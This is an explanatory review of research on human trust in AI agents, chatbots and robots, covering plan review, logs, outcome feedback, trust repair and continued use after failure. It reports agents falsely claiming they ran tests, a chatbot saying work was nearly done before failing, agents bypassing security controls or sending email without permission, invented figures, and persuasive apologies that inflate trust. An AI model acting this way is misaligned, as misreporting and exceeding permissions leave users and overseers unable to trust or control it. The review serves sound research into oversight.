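An agent's plan gives people a chance to prevent an error only if they can recognise the error in the plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model that was already old by then. The agent wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each step as the agent worked, do both, or do neither.

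Participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. These are the results for the 63 people who had no chance to change anything:

| Task | Plan as the researchers rated it | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
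| Set and change alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book two flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

(The share who trusted each plan follows from the paper's scores for calibrated trust.)

People's trust hardly varied from task to task, while the agent's success ranged from 0% to 98%. The currency plan put both exchanges into a single step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. A person reading the plan would find nothing missing. The plan for Japan had no such flaw, but the agent then tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, which even an expert couldn't have foreseen from the plan.

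He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Across all groups, scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 on tasks where the agent's original plan was flawed, and from 0.75 to 0.97 where it was correct. These scores partly misrepresent how well people judged the agent. Someone who trusted the credit card plan was counted as wrong, although the plan usually worked, and someone who trusted the Japan plan was counted as right, although it nearly always failed. Trust would still look poorly calibrated under a fairer score, because it barely followed either the quality of the plan or its outcome. Over all tasks and participants, trust in a plan had a correlation of only 0.06 with the plan's quality and −0.29 with how risky the task felt, so people seem to have judged the task more than the plan.

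Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate. It also lowered the average quality of good plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Editing improved the currency plan, but only enough for 10% to 13% of people to get both exchanges done.

Approving each step helped more with the trip to Japan, where the error came after the plan. The share of correct results rose from 6% to 23%, but people's trust in the outcome was no better calibrated than when the agent worked alone. Involving people in a task can therefore improve the result without teaching them when to trust the agent. People who took part in both planning and execution also reported a heavier mental load.

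Watching the agent carry out the plan helped somewhat. Among people who could only watch, trust fell from 89% for the currency plan to 52% for the result, which was wrong every time. Newer agents presumably write far fewer plans with such basic errors, so trusting their plans will more often be right. Users may then get little practice at finding the flaws that remain.

### Logs and reports

Unlike a plan, a log records what the agent actually did, but it is useful only if someone looks in the right place. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. As with the plans, their confidence was a poor guide to whether the work was sound, since it was about the same across tasks even though how often they caught defects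 varied substantially.

Logs can also show too much for people to notice what matters. In Pochampally and colleagues' study, a terminal window next to the chat showed the agent's file operations, yet some students were surprised when it saved a file without warning. Even a clear log of the email it sent would have come too late, whereas a preview would have given the student the same information in time to act on it.

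Many people don't read the log and rely on the agent's own report instead. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that such reports mentioned only about 9% of the agents' actions. Most of the unsupported claims that the researchers examined by hand described a result when the agent hadn't taken the action that would have produced it. For example, an agent might report that its code passes every test when it never ran the tests. A summary has to leave things out, but users need to know whether the tests were run.

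A better display may make checking easier. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned record of an agent's work helped 12 participants find errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. This fits the maze results, where people caught more errors when checking took less effort. With so few participants, the size of the gain is very uncertain.

### Seeing how the answer turned out

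People can use outcome feedback without understanding how a system works. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* compares outcome feedback with explanations in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants read about couples who had met through speed dating and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Treated as yes-or-no predictions, the AI's estimates were right about 79% of the time.

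Some people saw a chart of the facts that most influenced the AI's estimates overall, some saw a chart for each estimate, and some saw no chart. Half of each group also learned what each couple had decided before going on to the next couple.

The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI's estimate. Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI's 80% and moves to 60% has gone half the way, which scores 0.5. This is a measure of reliance more than of trust, but it has the advantage of catching small changes. The table shows the estimated effects in standard deviations, taken from the middle of each reported range:

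| Added information | Trust, experiment 1 | Trust, experiment 2 | Error, experiment 1 | Error, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | +0.30 | +0.27 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Chart of the AI's reasons overall | +0.15 | +0.09 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Chart for each estimate | +0.13 | +0.14 | −0.05 | +0.01 |

Feedback raised trust in both experiments, but reduced error significantly only in the first. The charts had no reliable effect on trust and no significant effect on error. Combining the charts with feedback didn't help either. Ten scored predictions may have been too few for people to learn from feedback which of the AI's reasons tend to go with its mistakes.

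Trust rose more than performance partly because feedback made people's reactions more extreme. With feedback, they moved past the AI's estimate 21.3% of the time, versus 8.5% without it, and away from the estimate 6.6% of the time, versus 3.2%. The researchers blame both reactions for the disappointing performance.

Moving away from a better forecaster is clearly a mistake on average, but moving past it may not be. In the study's own data, people's estimates continued to improve until they had moved about twice as far as the AI recommended. The main measure of error also rewards bold guesses. If a couple really has a 70% chance of a second date, a guess of 70% will miss by 42 points on average, while a guess of 100% will miss by only 30. (The participants' pay followed a different formula, under which 70% was the better guess.)

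Feedback could also lose some of its benefit because people trust the AI less after it misleads them. When people who got feedback had moved from a better estimate of their own toward the AI's, the effects on the next couple were about −0.19 on trust and +0.38 on error, in standardised units. Neither effect was statistically significant among people who got no feedback. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that feedback can make trust less accurate for the next decision even while it improves trust on average. A single couple is very weak evidence of how good a forecaster is, and people seem to have given it too much weight.

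Because this AI was better than most participants, higher trust was usually more accurate. The experiments don't show how feedback would affect trust in a weak system, but it ought to lower trust, as seeing a model's errors did in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues. A designer who only wanted to sustain trust would hide a weak system's results from users.

### Minutes of use

Most of this evidence comes from people who used a system once and briefly. Kizilcec's students each reacted to a single grade. In the other main experiments, people made repeated decisions, but within one session:

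| Study | AI answers or tasks per person | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Steyvers | 50 answers | 9 minutes |
| Bansal and colleagues | 50 reviews or 20 logic questions | 13 or 16 minutes |
| *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* | 10 scored predictions | Under 20 minutes |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 30 mazes, or 15 large ones | 20 minutes |
| He and colleagues | 6 tasks | 30 to 40 minutes |

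(Some of these lengths are the researchers' own estimates.)

The speed dating study doesn't clearly show that feedback increased trust within a session. It reports an increase because people who followed the AI more for one couple also followed it more for the next, but the same pattern would appear if some people consistently trusted the AI more than others and nobody's trust rose. Li and Steyvers provide clearer evidence of learning because they compared the same people's judgements early and late in the session.

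Explanations and logs could become less effective over time, because someone has to keep reading them. If a mistake costs 50 cents and the AI errs one time in five, perfect checking saves an average of 10 cents per answer. If it errs one time in a hundred, checking saves half a cent. People may therefore stop checking as a system improves, and miss the rare errors that remain. A visible failure could bring their attention back, as it did for some people in *Looks Fine to Me*, but the effect didn't always last.

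Outcome feedback avoids this problem when it arrives without any effort from the user, but in ordinary life it is often incomplete. A driver who follows her app learns how long its route took, but not how long the other road would have taken. She could use the app for years without finding out how often its route was the faster one.

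## What restores trust after a failure?

When a navigation app leads a driver to a closed bridge, she knows at once that the app was wrong, and she trusts it less. The app can apologise, explain the error, promise to do better or find her another way across. Researchers call all of these responses trust repair.

Words alone seem to restore little trust. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes an analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan. They pooled 22 studies of human-robot trust repair, with 3,763 participants, and compared robots that tried to restore trust after a failure with robots that didn't. The attempts had a small overall effect, which Esterwood described as statistically significant but too small to be useful. Apologies and explanations did best.

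A small effect is usually taken to be about a fifth of a standard deviation. If apologies raised trust by that much, a random person who had heard one would have about a 56% chance of trusting the robot more than a random person who hadn't, compared with 50% if apologies did nothing.

Single experiments can easily miss an effect this small, which may be why earlier results looked contradictory. *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human-robot interaction; Esterwood and Robert, 2022) listed three studies in which apologies restored trust, two in which they didn't and one in which they did harm. Explanations had restored trust in only one study out of six, yet they were among the best strategies in the pooled results. An experiment with 40 people per group would detect an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation only about one time in seven, so a small but real benefit could produce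 that record.

### What each response tells the user

After the closed bridge, the app could respond in at least six ways:

| Response | What the app might say or do | What this implies about the cause | What this implies about the next trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | "Sorry, I got that wrong." | The app was at fault | Very little |
| Denial | "My route was right. Something else went wrong." | The app wasn't at fault | It is as reliable as before |
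| Explanation | "My map was two weeks old." | The map was out of date | It depends on whether the map is now current |
| Promise | "I'll get the next route right." | Nothing | It will do better |
| Compensation | A free month's subscription | Nothing | Nothing directly |
| Correction | It updates the map and finds an open bridge | It can find and fix this fault | The same failure is less likely |

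According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), apologies are thought to work by encouraging forgiveness, and explanations by informing people. Forgiveness can raise trust even if the system hasn't changed, while information can raise or lower it. For example, if a navigation app explains that it updates its maps only once a month, a driver has good reason to trust it less near roadworks.

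Real responses to a failure often combine several ways of restoring trust. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), the longer of two explanations for a wrong delivery included a cause (a smudge on the robot's cameras), a correction (a member of staff had cleaned the lens) and a promise that the error wouldn't happen again. If people preferred it to a one-line explanation, the reason might be the correction or the promise rather than the extra detail.

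Compensation was the most effective repair in *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), an online experiment with repeated violations, even though it gives people no direct information about the fault. This may be because a company that refunds every bad route will lose money unless bad routes are rare, so a standing offer of refunds is some evidence that the company expects its app to work. A one-off gift after a complaint is much weaker evidence.

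### Poor performance and broken rules

The best way to restore trust may depend on whether a system performed badly (a competence violation) or broke a rule (an integrity violation). In a 2004 study of trust between people, Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks found that an apology works better after a competence violation and a denial works better after an integrity violation. A common explanation is that people think skill can improve, so admitting a mistake does limited harm. But a single dishonest act can convince them that someone is dishonest, and admitting to it removes any doubt that it happened.

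It is unclear whether this holds for machines. Some early robot experiments suggested it does, but Esterwood and Robert's review cites one that found no significant difference between denials after competence violations and denials after integrity violations. They suggest that a denial works only if people are unsure what happened. In most robot experiments, people plainly see the robot drop the package or take a wrong turn. Denials restored trust in one study that presented the failure in audio, but not in one that showed it on video.

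More recent experiments give little support for denials. In the lab study *Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025), a robot's denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, after both kinds of violation.

Explanations also seem to work less well when the system acted deliberately. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that explaining an error restored every measured aspect of trustworthiness, but explaining a choice restored only perceived ability, not perceived integrity or goodwill. The results were the same for human and robot partners. The difference between errors and choices makes sense. If the app explains that it took a toll road to save time, the driver learns that it can plan a route well, but also that it will put speed above her instructions.

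A false denial would be especially risky for an AI agent. If the agent sent an email without permission and denied it, the user could find the email in her sent folder and learn that the agent had also lied. But if she had switched off the approval step herself and forgotten, the agent could truthfully deny the violation, and explaining what happened would make her trust more accurate.

### Three failures in a row

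Most failures that matter to users recur. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises with a robot that made three mistakes. The World Economic Forum (2023) reported that none of the four strategies fully restored how trustworthy people considered the robot.

In a related experiment by the two researchers, 400 people each checked ten boxes that a robot fetched for them in a simulated warehouse, earning a point for each right decision and losing one for each wrong one. In four of the five groups, the robot brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth turns. After each mistake it apologised, denied the error, promised to get the right box next time or said nothing, depending on the group. In the fifth group it made no mistakes. People could tell that the denials were false by comparing the box's serial number with the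 one on their screen.

This schedule allows only two correct boxes between failures. *When Robots Say No* (2025) similarly notes that the continued violations in the three-strikes study may have left trust no time to recover. The results therefore don't show whether an apology followed by a long run of good work would restore trust.

Full recovery of trust is also the wrong goal. If a robot has brought the wrong box three times in ten, a user who expected it to be almost perfect should now trust it less. An apology that restored her original level of trust would undo what she had correctly learned about the robot's reliability.

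### Broken promises

A promise carries an extra risk because the system may break it. The warehouse robot that promised to get the right box did so twice and then failed again. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which trust dropped more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after simpler repairs. It also notes that apologies, explanations and promises all lose their power to repair trust as violations accumulate.

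If a system fails again after a promise to improve, the failure can damage trust as both a competence violation and an integrity violation, because the promise was broken. But the promise also raises expectations, which would make the next drop in trust larger even if nobody cared that it was broken.

Suppose a driver thinks there is a 50% chance that her app's map has been fixed. A fixed app fails on 5% of trips and an unfixed one on 40%. By Bayes' rule, another failure should lower her confidence in the fix to 11%. If a promise had first raised her confidence to 80%, the same failure should lower it to 33%. With the promise, her confidence falls further (47 points instead of 39) but ends up higher.

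So a sharper drop in trust doesn't prove that the promise did harm. Proving that would take an experiment in which trust ended lower than it would have without any promise. That result seems likely if people conclude that the system makes promises whether or not it can keep them, since they would then have no reason to believe its next promise or explanation.

### How should a chatbot apologise?

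Chatbots often apologise, and they can tailor each apology to the mistake. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella et al., 2025) compared three styles of apology: rote, which only said sorry; explanatory, which added the cause of the mistake; and empathic, which acknowledged the trouble it might have caused. The 162 participants read conversations between a chatbot and a user called Alice, then chose between pairs of apologies.

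| Chatbot's mistake | Order of preference | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the wrong time for a booking | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Suggested nursing or teaching to Alice because of her sex | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others |
| Invented a reference to a research paper | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

People who chose the explanatory apology mostly said they liked knowing what had gone wrong. Those who rejected it often complained about unnecessary detail or excuses. In the career example, the chatbot attributed its error to stereotypes in its training data, and some people thought it was shifting the blame.

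The explanations also differed in what they implied about future errors. For the booking, the chatbot said it had overlooked a time zone, a specific mistake it might avoid next time. For the invented reference, it said it produces answers from patterns in its training data without checking them, so anyone who took this seriously would expect it to invent references again. Perhaps this is partly why people had no clear favourite in that case. If so, the explanation may have been useful even though it wasn't popular.

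The study measured which apology people preferred, not how much trust each one restored. Every apology came with the same successful fix, and Alice always thanked the chatbot. No group saw the fix without an apology, so the experiment can't show that apologizing helped.

### Who should correct the mistake?

A chatbot can also correct its own error or leave the correction to another source. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (June 2026), Sen and Lee recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and told them its favourite food. Drew also made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Either Drew itself, a web page or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry later corrected the claim.

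| Who made the correction | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) | Fall in belief in the false claim (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections were about equally effective at changing people's beliefs, but people thought better of Drew when it corrected itself. Some saw the self-correction as a sign of honesty or an ability to learn. One person in the expert group decided that Drew had been friendly to cover up a lie.

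Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction was the only method that didn't damage Drew's credibility. The experiment can't establish that because it didn't measure trust in Drew before people learned of the error. Self-correction may have prevented the damage, or only reduced it. (The main tests also correspond to 102 people rather than 120.)

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, February 2026) suggests that some damage to trust in a human expert remains after an error is corrected. In the study, 157 people planned a term's courses with a simulated academic advisor. In some versions, the advisor overlooked an invalid choice. The advisor then found the error in a rule book or asked an AI assistant to check, or the AI flagged it automatically. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

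People still trusted the advisor less after an error and were less willing to use the advisor again, even when the advisor found the error without AI. The loss of trust was generally largest in that version, although the differences between the versions weren't statistically significant. Correcting your own mistake may therefore be better than letting someone else do it, as with Drew, but it may still leave you worse off than if you had made no mistake.

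People who saw the AI assistant correct the advisor's error didn't trust the assistant significantly more than people who saw it when there was nothing to correct. The study had only about 26 people in each version, so it could have missed a small gain in trust, and the AI was always right when it intervened. But the result fits what happened with Dr. Kerry, whose correction also fixed the problem without restoring trust in the one who had caused it.

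The credit a chatbot deserves for correcting itself depends on what share of its errors it catches. Suppose it makes ten errors in 100 answers. If it corrects two of them, 8 of the other 98 answers are wrong, or about 8%. If it corrects nine, 1 of the other 91 is wrong, or about 1%. A user who sees one correction can't tell which kind of chatbot she has. She will never hear about most of the errors it misses, so she may well give it too much credit.

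### Saying sorry and doing better

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tracked trust through a success, a failure and an apology. In their lab, 30 students built a small wall from foam bricks with help from a four-legged robot, which delivered bricks in one task and reported how many were left in another. After it failed, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, moved as follows:

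| When people rated their trust | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Before working with the robot | 65.3 | |
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a short pause | 65.2 | 61.0 |
| *Share of the loss recovered after the apology* | *44%* | *38%* |

In the delivery task, the apology restored 8.6 of the 19.5 points of trust lost after the failure. This returned trust to its level before participants had worked with the robot, so the recovery was full only if measured against that starting point.

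It is also unclear how much of the recovery the apology caused, because every participant received it and there was no comparison with a robot that failed and stayed silent. Trust might have risen somewhat anyway as the annoyance wore off. The overall score combines different impressions. After the delivery apology, people rated the robot's warmth higher than they had at the start, but their ratings of its competence only partly recovered, which was reasonable because the robot still hadn't shown that it could deliver a brick.

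Evidence that a system has improved can restore trust. Sen and Lee cite a 2024 study by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves in which updates showing that a system had improved raised trust above its initial level. In *REX* (2024), robots that fixed a problem and explained it earned more trust than robots that did nothing. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the fix from that of the explanation. But among the robots that made a fix, those that explained the reasoning behind it earned more trust than those that only named the type of problem. Explaining a real repair may therefore increase trust further.

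Performance alone can also fail to restore trust. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, bets stayed low even after the AI had recovered. A truthful announcement could help by letting people know that their old evidence is out of date. Guo and Yang's model gives an estimate of how much. In the earlier example, one bad route lowered a driver's trust in her app from 0.80 to 0.53, and she needed ten good routes to regain it. Suppose the app displays a notice that the fault is fixed, and she believes it enough to give the bad route half its weight. Her trust immediately rises to 0.64, and she needs only five good routes to return to 0.80. If she could check for herself that the map was now correct, she might reasonably ignore the bad route.

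### When repair makes trust less accurate

The same announcement would be harmful if the fault were still there. Suppose an update lowers a system's accuracy from 90% to 60%. After seeing a few errors, its user trusts it to be correct 65% of the time, which is close to its real accuracy. A persuasive apology from the system then raises her trust to 80%. The system is no more accurate than before the apology, but her trust is now 20 points too high instead of 5.

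This could also change what she does. Suppose she correctly thinks she would get 75% of cases right by herself. She will do the work by hand when she trusts the system 65%, but hand it over once the apology raises her trust to 80%. That results in 15 fewer right answers in every 100 cases, even though researchers studying trust repair would record the apology as a success.

In the warehouse experiment, a robot's apologies and denials restored trust better among people who thought it could have feelings. The researchers measured this belief but didn't change it, so something else about those people may explain the result. If the belief is the cause, a designer could make a robot's apologies more effective by making it seem to suffer, without making it any better at picking boxes. The researchers warn that this may be deceptive, and that effective trust repair can lead people to trust a robot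 when they shouldn't.

It is safer for a system to claim only as much improvement as its developers have verified. If they have fixed the fault, the system can describe the fix. If they haven't, it can still apologise, but it should warn that the failure may happen again and say when the user should check its work. This will restore less trust than a confident promise would, which is appropriate when the system hasn't improved.

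After an integrity violation, changing what the system can do restores trust better than a promise, because the user can check the change. If an agent has sent an email without permission, its developer can add a setting that blocks every outgoing email until the user approves it. The user can test the setting in a minute by telling the agent to send an email.

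## Why do many people keep using systems that have failed them?

A driver whose navigation app took her to a closed bridge may be furious with it that evening and still use it the next morning, even though she trusts it less. By contrast, many people in experiments on algorithm aversion stopped using a model after watching it err, but they had one task and a ready substitute. Outside the laboratory, someone let down by a system can keep it for other tasks, check it more closely or put up with it.

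### Daily users who carried on

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, July 2026), an ethnography, which is a study of people in their everyday surroundings. It covered 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and June 2025, most of whom were recruited because they used a chatbot every day. Participants sent in videos of three notable experiences with AI, then talked to researchers for about two hours at home or at work.

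Participants in the study most often reported that AI had made them more capable of shaping their own lives. People who felt this rarely changed how they used AI after it made errors, even when the errors had serious consequences. One business owner, given the pseudonym Rhonda, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it. She also credited AI with helping her leave a religious cult, which mattered much more to her than one failed presentation.

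Sal, a medical student, had a long exchange with a chatbot about investing before he found out that it had made up a key figure. He laughed it off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

Someone may find a chatbot useful enough to rely on without trusting it. This fits well with Lee and See's 2004 account, which separates trust from reliance. Beacock and colleagues nevertheless conclude that traditional theories of trust may no longer explain how people use chatbots, because users judge what a chatbot does for them more than how reliable it is. Their participants did describe sudden surges of enthusiasm, whereas Muir's theory would predict trust that builds in stages.

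The study can't show how common such people are, because it included only daily users, and anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad failure wouldn't have qualified. The researchers also relied mostly on what people told them and didn't count how often anyone used a chatbot before and after an error. They had no comparison group, so it isn't clear that feeling more capable made people forgiving. Someone who likes her chatbot might both overlook its errors and give it credit for her promotion. Google, which sells its own chatbot, funded the study and employed several of its authors, although most participants mainly used ChatGPT.

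People may also keep using a system that has failed them because they blame themselves for the failure, which gives them no reason to trust the system less. Participants who doubted their own abilities tended to do this. Lila, who used AI to improve her work emails, would get stuck revising a draft over and over and then berate herself for wasting time.

### Lived and imagined failures

Chatbots in early 2025 mostly gave answers. An agent that acts on someone's behalf can do more damage, so its users might be less forgiving. *Babysitting AI Agents*, the October 2026 study of agents that violate their users' expectations, tested this in two stages.

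The researchers first collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to help sort the failures people described into 23 types, such as ignoring an instruction, claiming to have done work it never did, and continuing to run without making progress. Only 4,367 posts, under 3%, described one of these failures. This percentage doesn't measure how often agents fail, because people also post about many other things and the model missed about a third of the failures described.

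In July and August 2026, 73 experienced users then each read about five of the failure types. For each one, they said whether it had happened to them and rated it on scales from 1 to 5. This table shows how far the ratings of people who hadn't experienced a failure differed from the ratings of those who had:

| Participant's experience of the failure | Ratings | Severity | Ease of noticing | Willingness to delegate again |
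|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had experienced it | 187 | – | – | – |
| Hadn't, but found it plausible | 114 | +0.60 | −0.48 | −0.87 |
| Found it implausible | 64 | +0.84 | −0.34 (not significant) | −0.98 |

People who had experienced a failure thought it less serious and were more willing to delegate again than people who hadn't, but their willingness was still only moderate. Average willingness across all the failures was about 3, the middle of the scale. Combining that with the differences in the table gives roughly 3.4 for people who had experienced a failure and 2.5 for people who hadn't.

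People were least willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed a security control to get on with its task, with willingness averaging 2.14. They also rated this failure the most severe, at 4.24, followed by exposing private information at 4.14. Both failures are closer to integrity violations than to poor performance, so users may forgive an agent for wasting their time more readily than for secretly acting without their permission.

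The more severe people judged a type of failure to be, the harder they thought it was to notice (the correlation across the 23 types was −0.61). Users can see flattery in an agent's replies, but the only record of a disabled security check may be in a part of the log that nobody opens. People may therefore keep using a system after some serious failures because they never find out about them. The correlation doesn't prove this, because participants were rating their impressions, and a failure may seem worse because it is hidden. The wording of the question also partly explains why experienced failures seem easier to notice, since someone whose agent had bypassed a control without her noticing would have answered that this had never happened to her.

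People forget failures too. Before reading any descriptions, participants tried to recall a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 of the 73 described a specific case that counted. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. If people forget minor failures this easily, those failures can't do much lasting harm to trust.

### Coping, or only the survivors?

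One reading of the table is that people learn to cope. One participant, whose agent had changed more than requested, discarded the changes and redid the fix by hand. The participant then began spelling out the limits of each task and inspecting the changes directly instead of trusting the agent's summary. They rated the failure only slightly serious and were somewhat likely to delegate again. People who had experienced a failure were more likely to suggest clearer instructions or manual checks, while those who only imagined one tended to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. Knowing a fix that works could well make a failure less frightening.

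The other reading is that the survey reached only the people who had stayed. Suppose 100 users experience a failure. Thirty rate its severity 5 and stop using agents, while 70 rate it 3 and carry on. A survey of current users will find an average rating of 3 among those who experienced the failure. Among people with the same mix of temperaments who have never experienced it, 30% will rate it 5 and the rest 3, for an average of 3.6. This produces the same 0.6-point gap that the study found for failures people considered plausible, even though nobody in the example changed their rating.

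The researchers' analysis allowed for some people giving harsher ratings than others in general. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because people can tolerate one kind of failure and not another. A user may have kept using a system that wasted her money because wasted money doesn't bother her, though she would have quit at once over a leaked password. She will then rate wasted money, which she has experienced, as mild and a leaked password, which she hasn't, as serious.

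Both readings are probably partly right, and some of the failures people experienced were probably minor. Someone whose agent once renamed a file without permission may have that in mind when she rates overstepping, however the study describes it. The study recruited people who often delegated to agents, and nearly half worked in software engineering, so it gives a good picture of how committed users live with failures but shows almost nothing about how many people stop using agents.

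### Following a robot that had got lost

The absence of people who quit can't explain the results of a well-known evacuation experiment, because the same people who saw the robot fail then had to decide whether to follow it. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues used a routine task to show people how the robot behaved, then staged an emergency to see what they would do.

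Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led 42 volunteers, most of them students, to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down. Once the volunteers were in the conference room with the door shut, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteers opened the door to find the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had entered through.

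According to Georgia Tech, everyone in a realistic simulated emergency followed a robot, however badly it had performed before. People questioned it only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people hadn't trusted a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suspect that people under time pressure saw the robot as an authority figure. *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (Wagner, 2024), which summarizes the group's work, also concludes that people tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't.

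People had some reason to follow the robot. The way back led through smoke, and a robot that can't find a conference room might still be able to locate a fire. The experiment also measured reliance at a single moment, so it doesn't explain much about why someone opens the same chatbot every morning. A person with seconds to decide and no better information can follow a guide she doubts, as the driver in a strange city followed an app she distrusted. The result does show that a visible failure may not be enough to stop people relying on a machine when they most need to think for themselves.

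### Years of use, and what surveys add

Evidence from people who have used one system for years is rare. In *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr and colleagues interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. The experts could say clearly what was wrong with the system but had come to trust it over time. Inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted their trust more than its known faults did, because they made it harder to understand and control. This suggests that people can get used to a consistent fault, and it fits the argument that updates can invalidate what users know about where a system errs.

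To protect their colleagues' well-being, the experts also overrode decisions they knew were correct, so these overrides were not a sign of distrust.

Surveys cover far more people but mostly measure worry instead of trust. Search Engine Journal's *Your Audience Uses AI But Doesn’t Trust It* (2026) reports an October 2026 YouGov poll in which 89% of American adults had at least one concern about using AI. Of those, 55% used it at least weekly, compared with 61% of people who had no concerns. So worrying about AI barely predicts whether someone uses it. But worrying about AI isn't the same as distrusting its answers. The most common concern was privacy, and only 46% worried about reliability or accuracy.

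Polls show that Americans are using AI more while remaining worried about it. The share who told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was again 52% in June 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of American workers who told Gallup that they used AI every day at work rose from 4% to 15%, according to Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It* (2026).

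These figures don't show that individuals kept using AI after it failed them. If 3 of every 4 daily users had quit since 2023 and 14 other workers in every 100 had started, Gallup would have found the same rise. The YouGov results give some reason to take that possibility seriously. Among people who used AI weekly, 52% thought its effect on society had been positive, compared with 6% of those who never used it. YouGov notes that using AI may make people more positive about it, or that people who already feel positive may be the ones who use it.

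These polls also don't show whether the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026 changed anything, since Gallup asked its question in May and Pew finished on 28 June. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on a later poll, conducted in October for ABC News and the Washington Post. In that poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers, and 57% thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally. A single poll can't show a change, and there seems to be no repeated poll yet that measured trust in AI tools both before and after those months.

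### Low trust from the start

Sal explained that he had no trust to lose. He has a point, because an expected failure lowers trust less than a surprising one. Many users do seem to start with low expectations. Tech Trenches cites a survey of 1,149 developers by Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, in which only 4% fully trusted AI-written code to work correctly.

But low trust explains only why a failure changes so little, not why people use the system in the first place. On its own, low trust should make them use it less. People may also describe themselves as warier than they were. Sal asked for investment advice and didn't spot the invented figure until late in the conversation, which is not how someone expecting errors behaves. He may have trusted the chatbot more than he realised, or remembered his trust as lower after it failed.

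### Benefits that outweigh the errors

The best-supported of the four explanations is that people can still gain on average from a system that sometimes fails. Suppose a chatbot saves someone 20 minutes on nine tasks out of ten and wastes an hour of her time on the tenth. Over the ten tasks, she still saves two hours. She gains on average as long as it fails on fewer than one task in four, so a single failure can lower her trust without giving her a reason to stop using it. If a failure wasted a full eight-hour day, she would gain only if it happened less than once in 25 tasks. This fits the agent study, in which people tolerated an agent that stopped too early but not one that bypassed a security control.

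Teddy, a salesman in the ethnography, thought the risk of an error was worth taking if the error was unlikely and its consequences would be minor. Someone who reasons this way can have well-calibrated trust in a system and keep using it after it fails, so continued use after a failure isn't in itself a sign of overtrust.

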